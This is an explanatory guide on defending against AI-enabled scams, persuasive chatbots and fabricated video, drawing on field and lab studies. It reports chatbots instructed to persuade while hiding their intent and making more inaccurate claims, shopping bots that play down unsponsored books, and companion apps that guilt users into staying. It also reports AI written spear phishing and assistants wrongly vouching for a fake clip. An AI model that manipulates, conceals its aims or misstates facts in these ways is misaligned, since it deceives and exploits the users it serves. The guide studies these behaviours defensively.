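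Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, report a more encouraging result from 20 European companies under one owner, with about 1,300 employees. Anyone who fell for a test email had to finish a lesson before going back to work, and unsafe responses fell from 8.5% in January to about 4.2% at the end of the year. But the companies had no untrained group for comparison. Some emails fooled nobody and one fooled 36% of its recipients, so a change in the mix of emails could explain much of the fall.

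### How long training lasts

Ho and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's scores on security quizzes rose after a lesson but fell back to their old level within four to five months. In one study, the gain disappeared after a month. At UC San Diego Health, even employees who had finished the compulsory annual course within the past 30 days clicked on simulated phishing links about as often as those who had not taken it for over a year.

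*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), based on a field study in a company, attributes the benefit of phishing lessons to the periodic reminder, not the content. Ho and colleagues describe the key comparison, in which employees who received lessons did no better than those who received only an email warning of consequences if they failed again. This fits the postal trial, where victims got repeated mailings. For a family, a short conversation about scams every month or two may therefore help more than a long course once a year, although no trial described here has tested that.

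### When AI writes the message

AI makes it cheap to write spear phishing emails, which are tailored to their recipients. In a test on 101 people, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) compared them with ordinary phishing emails. Of the people who got ordinary phishing emails, 12% clicked, against 54% of those who got tailored emails by human experts and 54% of those who got tailored emails that AI had produced without human help. With about 25 people in each group, the true rate for the AI emails could be from about a third to nearly three quarters. The AI did no better than the experts, but an expert can write only a limited number of tailored emails a day.

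*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) similarly found that participants rated AI-written emails based on people's public social media posts as more realistic and less suspicious than phishing emails collected from real attacks. The better personalised an email was, the less suspicious it seemed. The study collected ratings, so it doesn't show how many people would have clicked.

Some standard advice, such as looking for misspellings or urgency, is out of date. AI writes without misspellings, and in Tóth and colleagues' tests, urgent emails succeeded no more often than others. What the message asks for is still a useful warning sign, as it is in a phone call.

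Most people already know a good deal about scams. *4 in 10 Older Americans Have Lost Money to Fraud*, a survey of 1,696 US adults by AARP, an organisation for older Americans, found that 82% knew that a demand for gift cards to settle an urgent financial problem is a common scam tactic. Yet 41% of those aged 50 and over had had their money stolen or their personal information misused by criminals. Awareness may still help, since some people will have learned about scams by falling for one, and some frauds, such as the theft of card details from a shop, don't depend on fooling the cardholder. But because awareness is already so widespread, campaigns that only tell people that scams exist can probably achieve only limited further gains.

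### Passkeys and hardware keys

Clicking slightly less often does little to protect a person who receives many convincing fake emails. Suppose someone has a 10% chance of falling for each one, and training lowers this to 8.8%, the same relative reduction as in San Diego. If each email is an independent risk, the chance of falling for at least one of ten drops from about 65% to 60%. A passkey, by contrast, prevents the person from giving the login away even after a click.

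A passkey replaces a password with two linked cryptographic keys:

1. When the user sets up a passkey, the phone or computer creates a private key and a public key. It keeps the private key, sends the public key to the website, and records which web address the pair belongs to.
2. At each login, the website sends a new random number.
3. The browser checks the address of the page. If the device has a passkey for that address, it asks for a fingerprint, face scan or PIN, and then uses the private key to sign the random number.
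4. The website checks the signature with the public key and lets the user in.

Suppose a flawless AI-written email leads a woman to a perfect copy of her bank's login page at an address that is one letter off. Even if she is completely convinced, her passkey won't work there, because the browser lets a page use only the passkeys that belong to its own address. She also can't type the private key into the page or read it out to a caller, because she has never seen it. A six-digit code sent by text is less secure, since a criminal can enter it on the real page seconds after she types it into the fake one.

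A hardware key is a small device that does the same job when the user plugs it in or holds it against a phone. Its private keys cannot be copied off it. Passkeys on a phone usually sync through an Apple or Google account or a password manager, so losing the phone is less of a problem, but that account needs strong protection too. Anyone who relies on hardware keys should register two in case one gets lost.

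Criminals can still get around a passkey. Many websites keep the old password as an alternative, so a criminal can use a fake page to tell users that passkeys are not working and ask for the password. Users can prevent this by deleting the password and turning off texted codes, where the website allows it.

Account recovery is often the weakest point. A criminal can call the support desk posing as a customer who has lost a phone, using a cloned voice and personal details from a data broker. They can also persuade the mobile operator to move the victim's number to a new SIM card, then request a reset code by text. Account holders can reduce the risk by removing the phone number as a recovery method, keeping printed recovery codes at home, and asking the operator to lock the number against transfers.

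A passkey also doesn't stop a payment that the victim chooses to make. Someone who logs in to their real bank and sends savings to a fake trading platform has legitimately passed every security check. A passkey doesn't help if a caller persuades the victim to install software that lets the caller control the computer after login, or if the victim clicks on something that installs malware.

### Password managers and credit freezes

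On websites without passkeys, a password manager gives similar but weaker protection. It stores a different random password for each account and fills it in only at the address where the user saved it. If it offers nothing on a familiar-looking page, the page may be fake. The user can still copy the password in by hand, as a convincing scam message will ask them to, so the protection works only if they stop when the manager offers nothing.

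A password manager also lets people use a different password for every account, which protects them even if they don't notice an attack. Criminals who steal passwords from one company try them on other websites, where they won't work if every password is different. About 65% of the people in AARP's survey did not use distinctly different passwords for all their accounts. Anyone who breaks into the manager could get all the passwords in it, so it needs a long password that the user has never used elsewhere, and a passkey or hardware key if it accepts one.

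A credit freeze protects against a different fraud, in which a criminal borrows money in someone else's name. Lenders in the United States usually check an applicant's credit report before opening an account. A freeze stops the credit bureaus from releasing the report to new lenders, so most will turn the application down. US law requires the three national bureaus (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion) to set and lift freezes for free, but people have to ask each bureau separately.

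A credit freeze works no matter how many personal details a criminal has gathered, unless they are enough to get into the victim's account at the credit bureau and lift the freeze. It has no effect on existing accounts or on payments the victim makes. The owner has to lift it before applying for a loan or a new card, which is a minor inconvenience for someone who rarely borrows.

### Payment limits, delays and trusted contacts

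Payment limits matter most for investment frauds, which account for 71% of the AI-related losses in the FBI's figures. Many banks let customers lower the amount they can transfer in a day. At $1,000 a day, it would take nearly five months to send the $145,000 that victims of these frauds lost on average. During that time, the victim would have many chances to try to withdraw the supposed profits or mention the investment to somebody.

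How well a payment limit works depends on how quickly the customer can raise it. If the app raises it in a minute, a scammer can talk the victim through the steps. A delay of a day or more gives the victim time to make a callback or talk to a second person. Banks in Singapore also let customers lock part of their savings against digital transfers. Customers whose bank offers no delay can get some of the same protection by keeping most of their savings in an account with no card or instant transfers, ideally at another bank.

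A determined victim can still get round these protections. Investment scammers spend weeks building trust, and a victim who expects a profit may see the limit as an obstacle and patiently raise it. Limits therefore probably work better against a call that panics someone into paying within an hour than against a long deception. They can also get in the way of a house purchase or an urgent repair.

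A trusted contact is someone a financial firm may call if it suspects that a customer is being exploited. US brokerage rules require firms to make a reasonable effort to get the name of one. The contact can't trade or withdraw money. The firm can involve this person even if the customer never asks for help, but only if it notices something odd and makes the call. Customers need to choose the contact carefully, since relatives also commit fraud.

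### Call screening and scam alerts

In AARP's survey, 21% of people said they answered unknown callers at least half the time. Phones can filter some of these calls. The simplest setting sends callers who are not in the contact list to voicemail. Recent iPhones and Google's Pixel phones can also ask unknown callers for their name and reason for calling, then show the answer as text. Screening removes the surprise and gives the recipient time to think, but a criminal can give a false reason, and a call with a faked number may look like a saved contact and get through. Screening can also stop genuine urgent calls.

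Some Pixel phones can also analyse a call with an on-device AI model and warn the user if the call resembles a scam. *ScriptMind* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of warning on 98 people in South Korea. Participants listened to a scripted call from a supposed prosecutor and rated their suspicion at five stages. One group got no warning, another got a single warning when the caller asked for financial information, and a third got running predictions of what the scammer would say next.

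The warnings made no reliable difference in the first three stages. When the caller asked for financial information, average suspicion was 5.2 without a warning, 6.0 with the single warning and 6.3 with running predictions. At the last stage, the averages were 4.4, 5.6 and 5.7. The warnings therefore raised suspicion in the later stages, and a single well-timed warning did so nearly as much as running predictions. But all participants knew beforehand that the caller might be a scammer, and the experiment measured suspicion, not whether anybody would have hung up or paid.

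False alarms could reduce trust in these tools. Kim and colleagues' best model was right about 98% of the time on a test set that was half scams and half simulated calls from real police officers. If it did as well in daily life and 1 call in 100 were a scam, only about a third of its alerts would be correct. That is better than the 15% for voice detection in the previous section, probably because a caller's requests are better evidence of a scam than the caller's voice. Real calls are more varied than simulated police summonses, so accuracy outside the test could be lower.

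### What to set up first

The order below weighs effort against the likely benefit to someone with savings, an email account and a smartphone. The times are rough estimates.

Payment limits come first because more money is at stake. If limits and delays stopped only a tenth of the investment losses, they would prevent about 7% of all AI-related losses reported to the FBI. Passkeys are much more reliable, but personal data breaches, the category closest to stolen logins, make up only 2.1% of those losses. That figure understates the value of passkeys, since a criminal who controls someone's email can reset their other passwords and impersonate them to friends and colleagues. The main email account should therefore get a passkey first.

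| Step | Rough effort | What it protects against | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lower the daily transfer limit and move most savings out of easy reach | 15 minutes | Large or hurried payments to a scammer | A victim who raises the limit |
| 2. Add a passkey to the main email account, then to the bank, and remove weaker login and recovery methods | 30 minutes | Fake login pages | Payments the victim makes, and support desks that a caller can fool |
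| 3. Turn on call screening and scam alerts | 5 minutes | Some cold calls | Faked numbers and plausible excuses |
| 4. Freeze credit at all three bureaus (US) | 30 minutes | New loans and cards in the victim's name | Fraud on existing accounts |
| 5. Name a trusted contact at the bank or broker | 10 minutes | Long deceptions that the firm notices | Transfers that look normal to the firm |
| 6. Move passwords into a password manager | A few hours, spread over weeks | Reuse of stolen passwords | Passwords copied by hand into a fake page |
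| 7. Talk about current scams every month or two | A few minutes each time | A small share of every kind of scam | A message that fits the person's life well |

Steps 1 and 2 should come before the others, but the order of the rest depends on the person. Someone who never borrows loses nothing by freezing credit on the first day, and someone waiting for hospital test results should leave call screening until later. People who face targeted attacks, such as journalists, company finance staff and anyone known to hold a lot of cryptocurrency, have good reason to buy two hardware keys at step 2.

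## Resisting a chatbot that is trying to persuade you

Account settings and payment limits help keep money and logins from criminals, but a chatbot that argues for a policy, a candidate or a product doesn't have to steal either, because the users it persuades act willingly. People can control how they go into the conversation and what they do afterwards. In political experiments from 2026, a few sentences of warning before the chat removed up to half of the shift in opinion, while a label saying only that the other party was an AI removed none of it. In an experimental bookshop, a warning and "Sponsored" labels barely weakened a chatbot's sales pitch.

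### How far one conversation moves people

Later studies build on figures from two papers published in December 2025. In one of them, published in *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models argue with UK adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after a roughly nine-minute conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation. The average set-up moved opinion by 9.4 points. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start.

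The other paper, in *Nature*, is the study by Rand and colleagues in which chatbots argued for election candidates. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs*, Trump supporters who talked with a pro-Harris bot moved almost four points towards her, and Harris supporters who talked with a pro-Trump bot moved just over two points towards him. In Canada and Poland the shift was about ten points. The American shift was probably smaller because voters had already made up their minds about two very famous candidates. Rand told Scientific American that the American effect was "not huge" but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements. These participants shifted even though they knew the AI's purpose.

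Models released during 2025 remained persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven of them on 19,145 people. One question was whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. A chat with a bot raised the share of people in favour by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points for a campaign video. But the video lasted at most a minute, while the typical chat had seven turns and about 600 words from the bot, so some of the chatbot's advantage may come from holding people's attention for longer. In a second experiment, the effects ranged from 11.8 points for Grok 4 to 18.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

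Most of a chatbot's persuasive effect fades. In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of it remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues went back to 2,782 participants from their later contest between AI and human persuaders five to ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A lasting shift of two points could still decide a close election if a campaign reached enough voters. For one person, the larger danger is acting during the days when the effect is strongest, or having such conversations every week.

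### Long answers and false claims

In the *Science* study, the more persuasive set-ups were also less accurate. The most persuasive instruction overall was to lead with facts and evidence. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave it to one version of GPT-4o, 62% of the model's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive conditions, models made an average of 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7%, or six or seven, were inaccurate. Across all conditions, they averaged 5.6 claims, of which 16.0%, or about one, were inaccurate.

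Making false claims does not seem to make a chatbot more persuasive. One model became no more persuasive when researchers explicitly told it to make information up. The number of claims mattered more, whether or not they were true, which suggests that the errors are a by-product of getting a model to produce as many factual claims as it can.

Users are unlikely to protect themselves by spotting lies. In the contest with human persuaders, participants afterwards rated whether their partner had lied or made things up, and these ratings had almost no relation to how many of the claims were wrong (a correlation of 0.05). The AI made about 37 checkable claims in a typical conversation, which lasted about 14 minutes. Looking them all up at two minutes each would take over an hour.

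The AI was less persuasive when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human message length and pace. It made only about 12 claims per conversation, and its effect fell by 4.2 points, from roughly 14 to just under 10. Users can ask any chatbot for short answers, but nobody has tested whether that has the same effect, and the experiment did not test shorter replies separately from longer waits.

A reply full of statistics is not a reliable sign of a persuasive bot. When Chen and colleagues gave their models the same instruction to use facts, Claude and Grok became somewhat more persuasive, but GPT-5's effect fell from 20.4 points to 11.0. Across nearly 4,800 conversations, the use of sources and numbers had no clear relation to how far people's views moved. Suggestions to do something, such as signing a petition or calling a state representative, had the strongest relation. However, the researchers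 did not assign the strategies at random, so the bots that suggested action may have been talking to people who were already coming round.

### A warning before the conversation

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports the most direct test of a defence, in two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. In both, participants gave their opinion on a political topic, had at least three exchanges with a chatbot instructed to change it, and gave their opinion again. Before the chat, a randomly chosen group read a short warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, may have motives other than informing people, and may stress one side of an issue. Its central sentence was "They can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate."

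The first experiment, with 1,992 people, used GPT-4.1 and covered housing policy. The second, with 1,216 people, used Grok 4.5 and covered 15 questions, such as whether to raise the federal minimum wage. Some participants in the second experiment read an extra sentence telling them which side the AI would argue for. This addition made no measurable difference, so a warning may not need to identify the particular chatbot's aim.

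The average percentage cut in opinion change across topics was 48.1% with the warnings (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). In points on a 100-point scale, the average cut was 2.06, only about a quarter of the 8.42-point average change without a warning. The two results differ because the change without a warning varied a great deal by topic, and the calculations give the topics different weights.

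Other features of the design make it hard to estimate how much of the persuasion the warnings removed. The chatbot nearly always argued against a participant's first answer, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the second time anyway. Warnings can't prevent that drift, so they may have removed a larger share of the real persuasion than the figures suggest. But people who have just read about manipulation may be reluctant to admit that a chatbot influenced them, which would make the warnings look more effective than they were. A fair estimate is between a quarter and a half, and even a quarter is worthwhile for a warning of four or five sentences.

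The warnings did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI in general. Trust fell by 0.8 points on a 100-point scale, and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 2.4 points to a small rise. People can apparently become more careful about a chatbot's political arguments and still use chatbots for practical questions.

### Labels that say "AI" and labels that say why

Many proposals for protecting people from persuasive chatbots rely on identity labels, which are notices that a chatbot or piece of content is AI. EU law has required chatbots to disclose this since August 2026. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether such labels protect people. The researchers had 1,500 UK adults talk with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies, and told them that a campaign for the policy was behind the conversation. The chatbot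 followed the fact-heavy instructions from the *Science* study, which included not revealing that it was trying to persuade.

One group saw no label. A second had to view a card for at least ten seconds that said their chat partner was an AI chatbot, and a banner repeated this during the chat. A third saw the same card with an intent disclosure, a notice of what an AI system has been instructed to persuade the user of. The disclosure named the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted its instructions, and said the chatbot had been told to hide its aim.

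| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (100-point scale) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| Identity label | 13.1 points |
| Identity label and intent disclosure | 6.3 points |

The identity label had no detectable effect, and the experiment was large enough to rule out one of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Of those who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it, but it added nothing they didn't already know. In every group, 98% to 99% of participants said afterwards that they had talked with an AI, and 29.5% of the unlabelled group remembered a label that had not been there. A label might still be worth having where people cannot tell that something is AI-generated, as with a cloned voice on the phone or a post in a news feed.

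The intent disclosure roughly halved the shift, and the estimated effect was in the same direction for all 60 policies. People who saw the disclosure wrote slightly more messages, argued back more, and rated the chatbot as colder and more manipulative, but they did not become noticeably angrier. This fits the persuasion knowledge model, an older theory from consumer research that people reinterpret a message once they recognise the tactic behind it.

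The two labels also differ morally. The label disclosing the chatbot's intent removes the hidden purpose that made it manipulative. The 6.3-point shift that remains is closer to the effect of open argument, which a person may be content to accept. The other half of the original shift depended on people not knowing, or not thinking about, the chatbot's purpose.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose issues on which the earlier study had found strong effects, so the shifts would probably be smaller on a random selection. They also tested the disclosure as a package, so it is unclear whether the stated aim, the quoted instructions or the news that the bot had been told to hide its aim had the largest effect. A more practical problem is that the disclosure has to come from whoever runs the chatbot. Participants who saw it found the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted stronger penalties for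 the campaign, which gives campaigns a strong reason to omit the disclosure or write a misleading one.

### A lesson in how chatbots learn

Unlike a disclosure, a lesson about chatbots does not depend on the honesty of the people who run them. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tutorial in which the learner plays a language model in training. The learner guesses the next word in a sentence, imitates example answers, and picks the answer that people would rate more highly. The tutorial also shows how a model can pick up stereotypes and use emotional appeals. A control group watched a video on the history of AI.

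Each of the 274 participants then talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, one tried to get money out of people for no particular cause, and one helped book a hotel while favouring "Featured" ones. The tutorial lowered the odds that the chatbot would succeed by 42% (p = 0.045). This is a smaller cut in probability than in odds. If 40% of untrained people gave in, for example, about 28% of trained people would.

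That result is barely statistically significant, with a confidence interval running from a cut of about 4% to one of about 65%. Fan and colleagues tested people straight after the tutorial, so its effect a month later is unknown, and the phishing lessons companies give their staff are a reason for pessimism. The tutorial raised people's scores on a questionnaire about AI, but the higher scores did not explain why they resisted better, so it may have worked mainly as a long warning.

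People who had taken the tutorial were also more resistant to the charity bot, not only to the bot that asked for money for nothing. Among those who paid, they gave more to Save the Children than the control group did ($72 against $63 on average) and less to the other bot ($43 against $61). The tutorial may therefore have improved their judgement, not just made them less willing to give. But these averages cover only the people who paid, in groups of fewer than 50, so they are weak evidence.

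### A chatbot in a bookshop

Warnings have done much worse in the main experiment on buying. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book, which they expected to receive, from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books shown and marked them as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others used a chatbot running on one of five leading models, with instructions that varied by group.

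| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to push sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to push them and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

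Random choice would have produced about 20% in the first column. The second column shows what share of the books each participant named as promoted were actually sponsored, averaged across participants, with anyone who noticed no bias scored as zero. The conversation itself made little difference, but the share of people who took a sponsored book more than doubled when the chatbot was instructed to sell. A chatbot that hid its intent sold fewer sponsored books but still did much better than the search page, and hardly anyone noticed the bias.

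The warning told participants that the chatbot would promote some of the books, and the labels marked which ones. Together they lowered the share who chose a sponsored book from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.47). The data are consistent with a drop of up to about 12 points. Measured against the 26.8% who chose a sponsored book when the chatbot merely listed it first, the observed drop removes a sixth of the sales effect, and a 12-point drop would remove about a third. The comparison is also slightly less reliable than one between groups formed at the same time, because the two groups took part in separate studies about two weeks apart.

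In one study, chatbots sold sponsored books mostly by playing down the alternatives. They added caveats and doubts to their descriptions of unsponsored books, or described them in a flat line or two. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. These two habits were the best predictors of whether someone took a sponsored book, ahead of tailoring the pitch to the reader's tastes. Nearly every sponsored book also got lavish praise, so the study cannot show whether praise helped. Shoppers who watch for lavish praise may therefore miss the more important sign, which is how little the chatbot tells them about the other options.

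After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between groups, so people who got the sales pitch were about as attached to their books as the others. When the researchers then revealed what they had done, the share who kept the book fell by about five points in each group that had faced a persuasive chatbot. The drop was about the same in the group that had already seen the warning and labels.

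### Why purchases might be different

No experiment has examined why warnings worked for politics but hardly at all for books. The explanations below are hypotheses, and more than one may be right.

Salvi and colleagues suggest that the label informed people about the book but not about the chatbot's arguments. A shopper could see that a novel was sponsored and still take the chatbot's praise for it, and the doubts it raised about the others, as honest advice. In the political experiment, the disclosure of intent described the chatbot's own instructions. But the bookshop did warn shoppers that the chatbot would promote some products, so the contrast is only partial.

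The shopper may also have lacked the information to argue back. Someone who hears a case for a flat tax has probably already heard the case against it. In the bookshop, nearly everything participants learned about the unsponsored books came from the chatbot that was playing them down, and the researchers had asked them not to look anything up. Suspicion doesn't help much without another source of information. This explanation seems the most plausible, and it is the one shoppers at home can do something about, because they can look things up.

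A third possibility is that people saw no reason to resist. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so they were as good as the rest, and choosing one did readers no obvious harm. People may defend a political opinion more readily than a passing preference for a thriller. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no sign that their disclosure worked better on people who initially opposed the policy.

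The difference may also lie in what the researchers measured. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) sums up earlier studies in which disclosure changed how people rated AI content more readily than what they selected or shared. Moving a slider back a few points takes little effort, so ratings may overstate how much a warning protects people in politics. But Fan and colleagues' tutorial did change what people paid for and chose, and Orchinik and Rand's first experiment included a decision about where to send a donation.

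Researchers could easily test the first of these ideas by putting Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's card in the bookshop, with the chatbot's sales instructions quoted word for word. If more than 50% of people still chose a sponsored book, the label's wording would not be the problem.

### What suspicion costs

Chatbots also talk people out of mistaken beliefs, and suspicion makes them less effective at that too. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control is beneficial. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, argued for the economists' view over three rounds. Some participants first read that its training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The strongest version of this message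 included a picture of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a politician from that party.

Without any message, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest message it fell by 0.86, or 28% less. The share who gave up the belief entirely was 34.4% without a message and 22.1% with the strongest one. Those who had read the message wrote and argued more, as the forewarned participants did in the British experiment, but this time they were defending a mistaken belief. They also trusted AI slightly less afterwards and were less willing to let it challenge their views again.

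An accusation of party bias is a harsher message than Orchinik and Rand's warning. A milder note, which said that models have biases their makers try to correct, did significantly less damage than the partisan accusations. Whether Orchinik and Rand's general warning also weakens honest correction hasn't been tested, but it probably does, because users can't easily tell whether a chatbot is correcting them honestly. Whether the warning is still worthwhile depends on who runs the chatbot. A text from a campaign's bot deserves full suspicion, but the same suspicion towards an assistant with no side to argue would mostly protect the user's existing mistakes.

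Politicians can also exploit this. To get supporters to ignore a well-founded correction, they only have to say that the AI belongs to the other side. Asking who gave a chatbot its instructions, and what they told it to do, is therefore better than asking whether AI is biased, because the answer can give people a reason to trust the chatbot.

### Repeated conversations and companions

In every successful test of warnings, a researcher warned participants minutes before a single text conversation with a chatbot they had never used. Nobody has tested whether people can warn themselves, or whether reading about these experiments still helps a month later. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that their disclosure may become less effective as people get used to it. Salvi and colleagues think that repeated shopping with the same chatbot could either build trust, making its pitch more persuasive, or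 gradually teach people to see through it.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns long relationships with an assistant. Someone who has used one every day for a year, for work and for private worries, may give its opinion about an election or a pension fund much more weight than a stranger's in a survey. Such lasting trust is hard to create in an experiment, and none of the defences above has been tested against it.

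Some companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, put emotional pressure on users who try to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined 1,200 replies from six apps, including Character.ai, Talkie and PolyBuzz. An AI model played the user, exchanged a few messages, and then said goodbye with a line such as "I think I'll log off now." Two people sorted the manipulative replies into six types. In some, the chatbot implied that the user was hurting it by leaving. In others, it asked a string of questions that demanded an answer, or carried on as though the user had not said goodbye. This audit doesn't show how a lonely person feels on receiving such replies. A warning about one-sided facts seems unlikely to help much, since the pressure doesn't rely on facts. The simplest advice is to close the app without replying to whatever follows the goodbye, and to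 treat guilt about doing so as a reason to spend less time there. That advice is common sense, and no trial has tested it.

### A routine for conversations with a chatbot

The routine below is for conversations that could end in a vote, a payment, a purchase or a changed opinion. No trial has tested any of these steps as a person would do them alone, but some are much closer than others to what experiments have tested.

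| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Before starting, remember that somebody may have told the chatbot to persuade | Good for a warning that researchers give just before a political chat, poor for shopping, none for reminding oneself |
| Find out who set the instructions | Good for seeing the real instructions in a political chat, none for asking about them |
| Ask for short answers | Indirect: an AI held to short, slow replies moved people less |
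| Get the opposing case from somewhere else | None |
| Decide after the chat | Indirect: political effects mostly fade over months, but nobody has tested a delay of a day |

To judge whether a chatbot has been instructed to persuade them, users should first check the website or the sender to see who operates the bot and what the operator gains if they agree. If the operator is a campaign or a shop, that more or less settles the question. It does no harm to ask the chatbot as well. If it says it has a position to promote, that is probably true, but a denial is unreliable because the bot may have been instructed to give it, as the bots in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment were.

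A chatbot with a side to promote can present the other side badly, so users need a separate source for the opposing case. The bookshop chatbots undersold the alternatives without outright lies, by giving them a flat sentence and a caveat. A user can ask a different company's assistant for the best arguments against the position, without saying which side they favour, or turn to a newspaper or a knowledgeable friend. For a purchase, it helps to write down what matters (price, size, battery life) before talking to the chatbot, and then to compare its suggestion on those points with two or three alternatives it did not choose.

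Waiting before you act protects your actions better than your opinions. In the contest with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues also let participants donate some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children straight after a chat about the charity. The AI raised 14.7 pence more per person than professional fundraisers did. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate. The persuasion seemed to have worn off, but participants had already given the money. A few pence to a good cause is little to regret, but a contract, a large transfer or a public statement made in the same state of mind is harder to take back.

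Waiting overnight will not wear off much of the chatbot's persuasive effect, judging by how much remained after a month. It does give the person time to hear the other side, check the two or three claims that the decision depends on, and mention it to someone outside the conversation. If the chatbot or the site says that the offer ends tonight, the pressure is the same as in a scam call and calls for the same response.

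## Checking news, images and video

The best-supported way to check a news story or video is to search outside the post for who made it and who else reports the event. Studying the post itself works badly, since AI writes clean prose and its best videos fool most people. In trials, a long course in checking information had effects that lasted for months, while a short lesson had no detectable effect after two weeks. Labels, watermarks and chatbots can help, but a missing label or watermark is almost no evidence that the content is real.

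### Four habits

For someone looking at a phone, media literacy means leaving the page to see what others say about its source, finding where a picture or clip first appeared, checking the file for data about its origin, and waiting before sharing.

Teachers use the term "lateral reading" for the habit of leaving a page to check it. *Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) describes how researchers developed the method by watching professional fact-checkers, who open another tab and search for what others write about a site instead of lingering on its "About" page. This works for the same reason a callback does. Whoever runs a site controls everything on it, including the logo and staff list, but has far less control over what appears about it in newspapers or court records.

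People usually trace a picture with a reverse image search, which takes an image instead of words and lists pages that show the same one. For a video, the user searches for screenshots of a few frames. This catches real footage with a false caption, such as a flood from 2019 posted as this morning's. An AI detector can't catch that because the footage itself is real.

Origin data records which camera or program made a file. Few files have it, but it sometimes settles whether an image or video is genuine. Waiting before sharing a clip gives reporters time to confirm or refute the story, and few people need to share one within the hour.

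### One clip from start to finish

The Decoder reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, used OpenAI's video generator Sora to make a clip of a US immigration officer arresting a six-year-old child. According to NewsGuard's *OpenAI’s Sora*, the program typically produced a ten-second video in under five minutes. Suppose this clip arrives in a family group chat with the caption "Border, this morning. Share before they delete it."

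The woman who receives it doesn't forward it, despite the plea to share quickly, which is the same kind of pressure that scam callers use. She restates it as a specific claim she can check: officers arrested a small child at the US-Mexico border today.

Next she searches for the event in plain terms and looks for reports that name a place or witness, or include an official response. A filmed arrest like this would normally attract reporters and lawyers within hours. She finds only sites that embed the same clip and add nothing of their own, so she counts them all as one source.

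She then looks up the account that posted the clip. If it opened last month and has posted dramatic arrests from five cities, all supposedly filmed by its owner, she has a strong reason to doubt the clip. This doesn't prove the clip is fake, because people also repost genuine footage without credit.

Next she runs three screenshots through a reverse image search. An older copy from another country would prove the caption false, but the earliest copy she finds is this morning's post. She would expect that from either a new fake or genuine new footage, so it doesn't help her. She then follows the link to the original post, since messaging apps often strip data from files, and checks for a watermark or an origin record. She finds neither, which is also inconclusive.

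After about ten minutes, she concludes that the story is unconfirmed rather than fake, because a real arrest could look much the same in its first hour. She checks again the next day. If no newsroom with reporters in the region has confirmed the story by then, it is very probably false, and she tells the relative who sent it what she searched for. Asking a chatbot would have misled her, since ChatGPT and Gemini both identified NewsGuard's clip as authentic and wrote that news sources had confirmed the event.

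### Lessons in checking sources

Fendt and colleagues pooled 64 controlled studies of lessons in judging sources, with 17,120 participants. On average, trained groups scored 0.42 standard deviations higher than untrained groups (g = 0.42), which means the average trained person does better than about 66% of untrained people. Lateral reading had the largest average effect (0.55), but its margin of error overlaps with those of the other methods. Results varied so much that a similar new study could plausibly find anything from a small harm (−0.33) to a very large benefit (1.17).

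The lessons had a larger effect on how people searched (0.51) than on how well they judged credibility (0.29). Most of the studies took place in schools and universities, and none had participants with an average age above 46, so the analysis gives little guidance about retired people.

The best recent evidence for adults outside the classroom is *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* (2026), a randomised trial with a nationally representative sample of 2,666 people in Germany. One group learned to use lateral reading to tell trustworthy news outlets from untrustworthy ones, and another learned to search for specific claims. Both groups got slightly better at telling true from false, but some of the gains were too small to distinguish from zero. Two weeks later, the control group had also improved, and the researchers could no longer find a reliable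 difference between the groups.

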